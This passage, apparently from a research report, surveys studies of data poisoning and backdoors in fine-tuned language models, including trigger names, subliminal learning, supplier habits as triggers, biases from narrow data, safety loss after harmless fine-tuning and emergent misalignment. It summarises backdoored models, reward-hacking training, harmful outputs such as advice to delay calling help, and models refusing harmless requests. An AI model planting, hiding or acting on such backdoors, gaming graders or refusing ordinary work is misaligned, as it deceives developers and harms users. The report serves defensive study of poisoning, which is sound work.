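Finding the strongest sets took many hundreds of trial training runs, which few contractors could afford. But the attacker might not need access to the victim's model, because sets chosen for Llama also did better than random ones on six of nine other models for two of the planted behaviours, and on four of nine for the third. Experiments that use randomly chosen poisoned examples, including most of those above, may therefore underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

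Variety seems to help make a set of poisoned examples strong. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classifiers, using 20 poisoned images (0.04%) in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. On average, the attack succeeded 81% of the time when the images were chosen at random and 98% when they were chosen to represent the whole range of the collection. A method that tended to favour unusual images gave only about 51%, so variety helped when it reflected what was typical of the data. The percentages don't carry over to chatbots, but Muhamed and colleagues also noticed that their strongest sets covered varied topics.

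Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. In a second experiment, they trained models on 756 tasks and tried to make them fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They always used 756 poisoned examples but varied the number of tasks that contained them. When the examples were all in two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. When they were spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can reach only one narrow part of a dataset may achieve little even with hundreds of examples, so the risk depends on how much one supplier can contribute and to which parts.

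The broadest comparison is *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 open models in more than 200 configurations, each with 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. The attacker used no trigger word and wanted the model to mention a particular thing, such as a certain country, whenever it did one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. On that task, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% and reached as high as 91.5%, although the number and proportion of poisoned examples never changed. Answer length was one of the main influences. In one set of tests, the average success rate was 34% for answers of about 100 words and 11% for answers of about 1,000.

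The training method made an even larger difference. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, gave an average attack success rate of 4.7%. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, gave 43.1%. Sun and colleagues think that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence more thinly. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and the learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5-Turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples that gave 80% success fell from 90 to 20. LoRA may therefore be less vulnerable to poisoning than the comparison suggests.

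A high attack success rate can also overstate the effect of the poison. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts, using 1,100 alerts, 100 of them poisoned. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from one user. But one of the models dismissed 71% of those alerts when trained only on clean data, so the poison added only 29 percentage points.

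### Larger models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. This could help explain the pre-training results. If a larger model learns a backdoor from fewer examples, that could cancel out any protection from its larger dataset, as Souly and colleagues suggest.

Other evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. When Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to make a name seem positive, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. But when they tried to make models fail at any task, scores fell more for the 770-million-parameter model (37 points) than for one with 11 billion (25 points). Rando and Tramèr found that models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were compromised at about the same poisoning rate, and Sun and colleagues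 found no consistent effect of size between 2 billion and 32 billion. The effect probably depends on the planted behaviour, but these results give developers little reason to expect a larger model to be safer.

### Clean data that comes after the poison

Clean data seems to help much more when it comes after the poison than when the two are mixed. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 of them, the attack success rate was close to zero. A similar amount of clean data made almost no difference when they shuffled the poison through it.

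Clean data also gave some protection when it came before the poisoned examples. Twenty poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were too few to plant the backdoor after about 10,000 clean examples, but the attacker needed fewer poisoned examples after only about 1,000 clean ones. The researchers had no good explanation for this. With 100 or more poisoned examples, an attack at the end of fine-tuning worked well unless the learning rate had fallen by then, as it does in many training runs.

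Backdoors faded more slowly in pre-training. The speed also depended on how the researchers distributed the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to identify a pattern.

A small amount of clean data can weaken a backdoor much more if it targets the planted behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. However, a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to choose these examples.

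These results support OWASP's suggestion to fine-tune again on trusted data more than the advice to add clean data to the original mix. However, later training may not remove every backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which found that backdoors could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

Souly and colleagues also planted fairly simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests. More complicated behaviours might need more poison or fade sooner. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers models that act as agents, carrying out tasks instead of only answering questions. With poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005% in pre-training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after several later stages of training. Each rate had only one run, and the lower rates also meant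 fewer poisoned documents, so the low success could come from the rate, the number of poisoned documents, the later training or the difficulty of the behaviour.

### What remains true about small datasets

A few dozen poisoned examples, and sometimes fewer than ten, can be enough to compromise a small fine-tuning dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, about the same number would often work in a dataset a hundred times larger, so the usual explanation, that they make up a large share of the data, is mostly wrong. Fine-tuning may be vulnerable partly because little or no clean training follows it to gradually remove the backdoor.

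Diluting poison with clean data can make it harder to find without making it much weaker. Small datasets are easier to check in full, and automatic filters can have trouble when poison is rare. Wan and colleagues caught half of their 100 poisoned examples by discarding the 6.3% of the dataset that was hardest for the model to learn. Wang and colleagues tried a common filter on their full dataset of 454,451 examples, and it caught none of the 20 poisoned ones.

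A larger dataset may also contain more poisoned examples, if a malicious contractor writes some of the additions. Even if the phone company could trust everyone who wrote the additions, the original poisoned examples might be enough to plant the backdoor.

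## When extra clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Adding clean data to a dataset can sometimes make a backdoor stronger. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported several experiments in which poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. The researchers call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. This matters for the advice to use more sources, because honest suppliers who do the same job as a malicious one may provide this kind of clean data.

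### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model through training data unrelated to the trait. In an example from *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a "teacher" model is told that its favourite colour is emerald and then writes lists of numbers. A "student" model trains on the lists without seeing that instruction and becomes more likely to name emerald as its favourite colour. According to Clarke and colleagues, earlier work found that this happens only if the teacher and student start as the same model.

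Something similar may already happen in commercial training. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was sometimes confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both behaviours largely to the model that had written the fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. Subliminal learning is only one of seven explanations they considered, and they don't know what in the data carries the behaviours.

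Clarke and colleagues added a trigger, the name Michael, to the experiment with German answers and number lists described earlier. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was the teacher and wrote the 5,000 poisoned lists. Without the instruction to use German, the same model wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name.

A student trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. As the researchers added clean lists, the student began to answer in German when the prompt contained the name Michael. With 100,000 clean lists, it did so 72% of the time, even though the poisoning rate had fallen from 100% to less than 5%. It never answered in German when the prompt contained another name or no name.

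Adding clean data also adds training steps, which can strengthen a backdoor on their own. The researchers therefore trained a student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it still gave no German answers. Students trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones answered Michael in German at most 4% of the time, and about as often for names they had never seen. These checks cover only the two ends of the range, but they make extra training an unlikely explanation. Students that saw 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists only once answered Michael in German 84% of the time, so repetition wasn't necessary either.

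The researchers also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% when no lists were poisoned, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were, and fell to 0% when all of them were. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at the same 30% share, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Someone who trained a model on only the poisoned lists would have concluded that they were harmless.

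### Birds, grading tricks and handwritten digits

Three other experiments gave similar results without subliminal learning. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Training data | Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
| Bird names | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
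| Answers that game a grading rule | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, each of the 600 poisoned examples paired a request for a bird species on behalf of Michael with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. The clean examples paired requests on behalf of James or Alice with names from the same book that people still use. The researchers then asked general questions, such as how many states the US has, and had another language model judge whether each answer showed a 19th-century persona. With 20,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B usually took on the persona for Michael and rarely did so for anyone else.

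The rates in this experiment are probably too high. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona, and a stricter reader accepted an even lower percentage in a smaller sample. Most of the remaining answers contained scattered old-fashioned details. These details still appeared only for Michael, so the trigger had an effect, but a weaker one than we would expect from the 71.9% rate.

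The check on training steps was also less direct here. The researchers cut the number of poisoned examples from 600 to 100 for a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, while keeping the total number of examples and steps the same. The persona rate fell from 77.3% to 7.7%, so training for many steps on mostly clean data isn't enough if there are too few poisoned examples. But longer training on the 600 poisoned examples alone might still have worked. Better evidence comes from datasets fixed at 5,000 examples, where every mixture took the same number of steps. For Qwen3-8B, the average persona rate was between 39% and 61% when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, and no higher than 4.9% when all of them were.

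The third experiment used reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stated measure without doing the task properly. In one poisoned example, a user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says they will score it by its share of technical words, and the answer is little more than a list of such words. The trigger was an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples paired an ordinary instruction with the model's own answers to similar tasks.

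Every run in this experiment used 970 examples and the same number of training steps. When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned under the trigger instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. In one case, the model told a user to wait and not call anyone after a small child might have swallowed a battery. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%. The researchers reported each run at its worst point, which inflates the figures slightly, but runs on clean data alone reached only 5.4% by this method.

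The last experiment trained a small image classifier on 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and were labelled as 7. The researchers then tested whether the patch also made the classifier label a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. It did so 9.8% of the time without clean data, and 60.5% of the time when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. The number of training steps was fixed, so the classifier was trained on each poisoned image about 38 times without the clean data and about 8 times with it.

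All four experiments tested for behaviour outside the poisoned task. On the poisoned digits, 0 to 4, the network classified nearly every patched image as a 7 even without any clean data. But it also classified 83.5% of the unpatched images as 7, so the patch made little difference. Adding clean images corrected that mistake but also extended the patch's effect to unpoisoned digits.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to commercial models. The two language models are small, the researchers mixed the data themselves, and almost every language-model run used LoRA. With full fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it completely in six.

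Most experiments also used the name Michael, and none tested whether a similar name would trigger the behaviour. One student learned five languages at once, each triggered by a different name, when the names matched the languages, such as Pierre for French. With ordinary American names, it learned only two of the five.

### Which clean data has this effect

Clean data strengthens a backdoor most when it has the same task and format as the poison. In the reward-hacking experiment, Clarke and colleagues replaced the matching clean examples with four public datasets and kept the poisoned examples the same. The rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present fell from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding tasks, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with school mathematics, which is no higher than with poison alone.

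In the other language experiments, unrelated data had no effect. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the student never answered in German. In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B gave at most one 19th-century answer in 200 when the clean data consisted of general instructions. Modern names for the same birds as in the poisoned examples provided the best contrast.

Mixing unrelated data with the matching data offered only partial protection. In one test, a model trained on 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 clean lists answered in German 33.6% of the time. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered this to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to those instructions. A dataset that covers many subjects may therefore be somewhat safer than one with only more of the same task, but not if it still includes plenty of matching examples.

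The clean answers don't have to come from the model that wrote the poison, although the backdoor can be stronger when they do. With Gemma-3-4b-it, lists of random integers in the right format still raised the German rate to 38–46%, compared with 88–98% for lists written by the original model. Another experiment used a teacher that had learned to behave badly only for Michael. The student's rate of misaligned answers to Michael peaked at 74.6% when the same teacher also wrote the clean lists, and at 33.6% when the original model wrote them.

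The German backdoor depended on the trigger. When the researchers removed the names from every example in nine versions of the experiment, the German rate was 0% in all nine, including those where it had exceeded 90%.

The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B did not learn the backdoor from 400 poisoned lists but began to learn it at about 500. Near that minimum, too much clean data weakened the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates were between 10% and 24% for 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists, but no more than 2% for 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor persisted even with 400,000 clean ones.

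Larger batches made this attack more effective, whereas they made attacks harder in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. With batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, 500 poisoned lists had no effect, but with batches of 256 they had some effect in most runs. This may be because a training step has to include both kinds of example for the model to learn the contrast, but the experiments don't establish this. Developers who choose a batch size to resist one kind of poisoning might make another kind easier.

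### How the contrast works

In the poisoned data, a request for numbers and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could learn to associate the slight shift towards German with either one. It tends to associate the shift with the number task, because the task makes up most of the example and a small change in how the model responds to it is enough to fit the data. If Michael later asks for a story, the shift has almost no effect because the prompt contains no number task.

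The clean examples ask for the same lists, but their answers don't shift towards German. The model can no longer learn to shift whenever it does this task, because it would get the clean examples wrong, so it learns to shift when the name appears. If the name then appears in a request for a story, the model answers that in German too.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Suppose that a poisoned example shows one unit of the trait. Let t be the part of it that the student attributes to the task and g the part that it attributes to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training chooses t and g to minimise

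n_p · (1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c) · t² + c · g²

The symbols have these meanings:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c the number of clean ones.
- q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical apart from the trigger).
- a and c measure how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour. The effect is the same as adding a examples that contain only the task and c examples that contain only the trigger, none of which show the trait.

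The constant a is much smaller than c because the task is a much larger feature of each example than a name. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they add to a and increase the penalty for attributing the trait to the task.

At the minimum, n_p·(1 − t − g), (a + q·n_c)·t and c·g are all equal. Solving for g gives the paper's formula, in which L is the fraction of the trait that the student should show on an ordinary prompt with the trigger:

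L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The paper illustrates this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.3. Without clean data, the last term is 1,500/50 = 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. With 10,000 perfectly matching clean examples, the last term falls to 1,500/10,050, or about 0.15, and L rises to 0.69. The table gives these and a few other cases.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (q) | L |
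|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | none added | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0 | none added | 0.03 |

The formula reproduces the main patterns. More poison has almost no effect without contrast, even a loose match has a considerable effect, and too little poison limits L however much clean data there is. But the constants are illustrative, and L is not a percentage of German answers. The researchers assume only that the percentage rises as L rises.

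Measurements inside two of the students support this explanation. The researchers measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the direction associated with German. In a student trained only on poison, the activity had shifted a little for Michael (100 units) and for other names (51 units), although the student never answered in German. In a student trained on the mixture, it had shifted 600 units for Michael and very little for anyone else.

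The researchers describe the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it fails in some cases. It implies that poisoned data alone is never enough, yet Gemma-3-4b-it reached a rate of about 76% with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. It also leaves out batches, so it can't explain why too much clean data sometimes weakened the backdoor, or why the German backdoor never appeared with a simpler training algorithm.

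### Why earlier studies found something different

Earlier studies had found that clean data weakens a hidden trait or makes it appear only with a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who found that subliminal learning nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait. They also cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who used 90 poisoned examples to give a model a persona. Trained on those examples alone, the model showed the persona with or without the trigger. After the researchers added 3,000 harmless examples, it showed the persona only with the trigger.

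Two conditions probably account for most of the difference. One is whether anything marks the poisoned examples. If nothing does, clean examples of the same task contradict them, which would explain the result from Schrodi and colleagues. The other is whether the poison works without clean data. The persona examples worked without it, so adding clean data could only narrow when the persona appeared.

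Clarke and colleagues showed the effect of a trigger within a single dataset of risky financial advice. After training on 1,500 examples without a trigger, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as before training. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger, even with the same clean data, the model gave misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time to prompts with the trigger, and at most 5.4% of the time to prompts without it.

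That trigger was an instruction to be malicious, which could explain some of the effect. But a meaningless label also worked, at a rate of 39% to 44% with 6,000 poisoned examples. The researchers don't count this as homeopathic learning, because the poison already worked without clean data.

The format of part of a dataset can become a trigger without anyone choosing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful chat and computer code with security flaws. Training on such code can make a model misaligned in general conversation too. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the code examples, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% flawed code.

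These results are compatible with the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found. Their poisoned examples openly showed the planted behaviour, and they tested the models on similar requests, so the backdoor didn't need contrast to carry over to a different task. An attacker who can insert openly poisoned answers may need only a few dozen. The attack using number lists took at least 500 poisoned examples, but they contained no German for a reviewer to find.

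### When a supplier's habits become the trigger

Suppliers often have habits that set their examples apart. Suppose the phone company buys billing questions from five contractors, and one of them begins every customer message with "Good day". If that contractor's answers carry a hidden trait, the greeting could act as a trigger, as the name Michael did, and the other four contractors' examples would supply the contrast. A model trained on all five contractors' work might then show the trait whenever a customer wrote "Good day", even if a model trained only on this contractor's work showed no sign of it. Testing each contractor's data separately would not reveal the problem.

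Nobody has tested this with real suppliers. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar possibility for developers who train one model on answers from several specialised models. If one specialised model has an unintended trait and the others provide clean data, that model's subject could become the trigger for the trait. Tests that left out that subject would then miss the trait.

A further experiment suggests that labels added to finished data could be especially effective triggers. The backdoor became stronger when the researchers added the name Michael only after the teacher had written its lists. With 30,000 such lists, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 28% to 70% of the time even without clean data. A supplier could add a template or tag in much the same way, after someone else has written the content.

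Models learn to associate features of one dataset with a behaviour even when no attacker is involved. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose fine-tuning data is public. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. The model sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for.

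They found a similar problem with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. One mathematics dataset used it in 23% of its questions, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and many of its answers relied on a software tool that Tülu 3 cannot use. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model wrote code for that tool 50% more often and made more mistakes. The datasets were all in one mixture, so the other mathematics questions may have provided the contrast, but the study didn't test this.

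The risk could be lower if different contractors' work matches less closely than the clean lists in the experiments did, as it probably would, and the malicious contractor would have to supply enough examples. Subliminal learning would also require the contractor to write the answers with the same model that the company later fine-tunes. But this is possible if the model is openly available, and the bird and reward-hacking experiments suggest that other kinds of hidden poison don't require it.

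Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this as a defence. The experiments without names are encouraging, because the German backdoor disappeared once nothing in the prompts distinguished the poisoned lists. However, the researchers knew which feature to remove, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

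Some features are also very hard to remove. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. After another model had paraphrased the texts, a newly trained classifier was still right 91.4% of the time. These differences between chatbots may matter less here because they were in the answers, whereas a trigger normally has to be in the user's request. But similar differences could appear in the requests if suppliers use language models to write those too.

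Developers can also add examples in which a distinctive feature appears alongside normal behaviour. Tülu 3's data included about 250 examples that correctly rejected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues reduced this error by adding questions in the same form about true claims, with answers that accepted them. Similarly, if the phone company noticed that only one contractor began customer messages with "Good day", it could ask the others to begin some of theirs that way.

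## How narrow datasets create biases that attackers can use

A dataset can teach a model an unwanted rule even when every example is honest and correct, as Tülu 3's questions about inventions did. An outsider who discovers such a rule can exploit it without changing the data, and a malicious supplier can strengthen it with examples that would pass any check for accuracy. Adding more varied data is the usual remedy and sometimes works, but combining sources can also create new unwanted rules.

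### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a chatbot on 500 examples of loan advice from one branch. In 60 of them, the customer has unmanageable debts and lives in a region called Northmoor, and the answer is to refuse the loan. In the other 440, the customer has manageable debts and lives elsewhere, and the answer is to approve it. The bank wants the model to refuse people with unmanageable debts, but refusing people from Northmoor fits all 500 examples equally well.

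Only an approval for somebody in Northmoor or a refusal for somebody elsewhere would distinguish between these rules, and the dataset contains neither. Another 5,000 examples from the same branch might not contain any either, so a larger dataset wouldn't necessarily help.

Small datasets can also produce false patterns by chance. Suppose the bank's customers come equally from five regions, and region has nothing to do with debt. If a dataset contains only four refusals, the chance that all four come from the same region is 5 × (1/5)⁴, or 0.8%. The model could then learn that debts matter only in that region, because no example shows otherwise. But a customer's message has many other features. With 100 unrelated features that each divide customers into five equal groups, the chance that all four refusals fall in the same group for at least one feature is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. With ten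 refusals, it is about 0.005%. More data therefore quickly makes such coincidences unlikely, but it doesn't remove patterns that come from how the branch works.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately selected 4,038 restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive review whenever the word "ambiance" appeared. The original collection had many reviews that broke this pattern, and the researchers kept 4,279 of them for testing.

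A false pattern can affect a model even when the data contains exceptions to it. In experiments on bird photographs, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a false cue was easier to learn the more often it matched the correct label. A cue that matched 95% of the time influenced the model's predictions more than one that matched 78% of the time. A few exceptions may therefore not be enough to keep a model from relying on a strong false pattern.

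### Using a bias without touching the data

An outsider could discover the bank's Northmoor rule by submitting the same application with two different addresses. Anyone with unmanageable debts could then get approved by claiming to live elsewhere. The address would work much like a trigger, although nobody planted it. Gipiškis and colleagues include this general method in their list of risks, describing it as inputs that fool a model by exploiting false correlations it has learned. Such inputs can also work on models with different designs and training data.

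Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for these rules automatically and only needs to send a model prompts and read its answers. In each round, another language model writes about 360 prompts with different combinations of features, such as a topic or a required format. The tool scores the answers for a chosen fault, then uses the features of the prompts that produced the worst answers more often in the next round.

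The researchers tested this on seven models, most of them released in late 2025. When they searched for harmless requests that a model would refuse, all 75 of the final prompts worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only about 1% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned vouchers and invoices. The researchers found various kinds of faults, most of which persisted when the prompts were reworded. They couldn't inspect the commercial models' training data, so they could only infer that it had caused these faults.

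They had more direct evidence for Tülu 3, because its data is public. Some examples in the data ask the model to extract information from a passage and answer very briefly. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the same style, but without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2, changed very little. Anybody who read the data could have found this weakness.

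### Widening a bias with correct examples

A malicious supplier could make an existing bias worse without writing any wrong answers. Suppose the bank's dataset is less lopsided, with refusals for 20 of 100 customers from Northmoor and 40 of 400 from elsewhere. A contractor adds 100 customers from Northmoor who have unmanageable debts, and correctly refuses them all. The refusal rate for Northmoor rises from 20% to 60%, while the rate elsewhere stays at 10%. A reviewer who read all the new examples would find nothing wrong, because the bias appears only in the totals. The contractor could also leave out Northmoor customers who deserved a loan, which would leave no suspicious examples for a reviewer to find.

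The closest evidence comes from correct examples that accidentally taught a false rule. Roughly 250 questions about false inventions made up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's 940,000 or so fine-tuning examples. Another 220 examples taught the model which organisation had made it, and it then sometimes claimed that the same organisation had made other companies' models.

Other data can strengthen such a rule. The invention questions belonged to a dataset of about 11,000 examples that taught Tülu 3 to challenge users' assumptions. When Murray and colleagues removed that dataset, models trained on the invention questions denied fewer true claims. An attacker might therefore need to supply only part of a pattern if honest examples already contain the rest. But this method is probably less precise than planting a backdoor, because the attacker can use only patterns that correct examples can show.

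### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

Many fine-tuning datasets contain only helpful answers. None of the phone company's customers asks for anything the model should refuse, so every answer in the company's dataset complies with the request. This may be one reason fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this with two public datasets of ordinary requests, Alpaca and Dolly. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through each dataset. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose as follows:

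| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Later models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 that complied with none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, they complied with 85.7% and 59.6% of them. Two other abilities that the researchers had trained into the models declined much less.

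A lack of refusals in the data can't fully explain the loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 refusals of harmful requests into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 refusals did no better (22.1%). The choice of harmless examples also matters. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they push a model's internal activity towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 examples that pushed least were safer than before fine-tuning, whereas training on random samples often made them less safe.

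Researchers disagree about what makes a harmless example damaging. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies that attribute the damage to examples that resemble harmful ones, to unusual examples, or to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the earlier safety data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the damage depends on the task and that similarity doesn't explain it. The first paper also examined 138 fine-tuned models and found that their internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, even when the models had become less likely to refuse. Fine-tuning seems to have affected the models' responses to harmful requests more than their ability to recognise them.

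Any user can take advantage of this kind of bias without having to discover a trigger. Qi and colleagues warned that an attacker might choose the harmless data that does the most damage, but they didn't test this. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) has since studied harmless examples built to weaken refusals. A ranking like DataShield's could help a developer remove such examples, though an attacker could use it to find them.

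### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

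They also tried two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither seemed to cause broad misalignment, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. In the original data, "write insecure code" and "act maliciously in general" fit the examples equally well, much like the bank's two rules.

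Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment in one of these controls. They repeated the experiment with the teaching examples and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time, so the effect varies between models.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The safe recipes provide a contrast that can strengthen a planted backdoor. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. These were two of the three cases the researchers highlighted.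 The model did as well as before on a standard test of truthfulness that didn't mention the sea.

Later training on clean data removed most of the misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times higher, but only 0.41%.

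Another remedy can also create a cue. Developers sometimes add an instruction to bad training examples to make the behaviour seem requested, so that the model won't adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that made GPT-4.1 identify itself as Hitler 31% of the time. In most of the models they trained, this nearly eliminated the behaviour when the prompt didn't include the instruction, but with it, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also showed the behaviour when given an instruction that used similar words but meant the opposite.

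Most of the other rates are low, so an outsider couldn't rely on getting a harmful answer. But someone who knew or guessed what a dataset contained could write prompts that resembled its examples and try many times.

### Answers from several models

If narrow data causes these problems, using several sources ought to reduce them. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this with AI-written answers in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They made two datasets from the same set of about 13,500 Dolly questions, one in which a single model wrote all the answers and another in which four models each wrote a quarter. They fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on these datasets, and on Dolly's original human answers for comparison.

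Using answers from four models helped preserve variety in the output. Training on one model's answers made the 8B model's vocabulary more repetitive and the model worse at predicting human writing. Its average perplexity on human answers rose from 8.3 to 11.0, whereas training on four models' answers lowered it to 6.9 and training on human answers lowered it to 4.3. The range of meanings in the answers didn't change significantly with any of the datasets.

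The effect on safety was mixed. The researchers combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and had another Llama model grade the answers. The table shows the share it graded as seriously harmful.

| Fine-tuned model | Size of the models that wrote the answers | One model wrote them | Four models wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Small | 66% | 59% |
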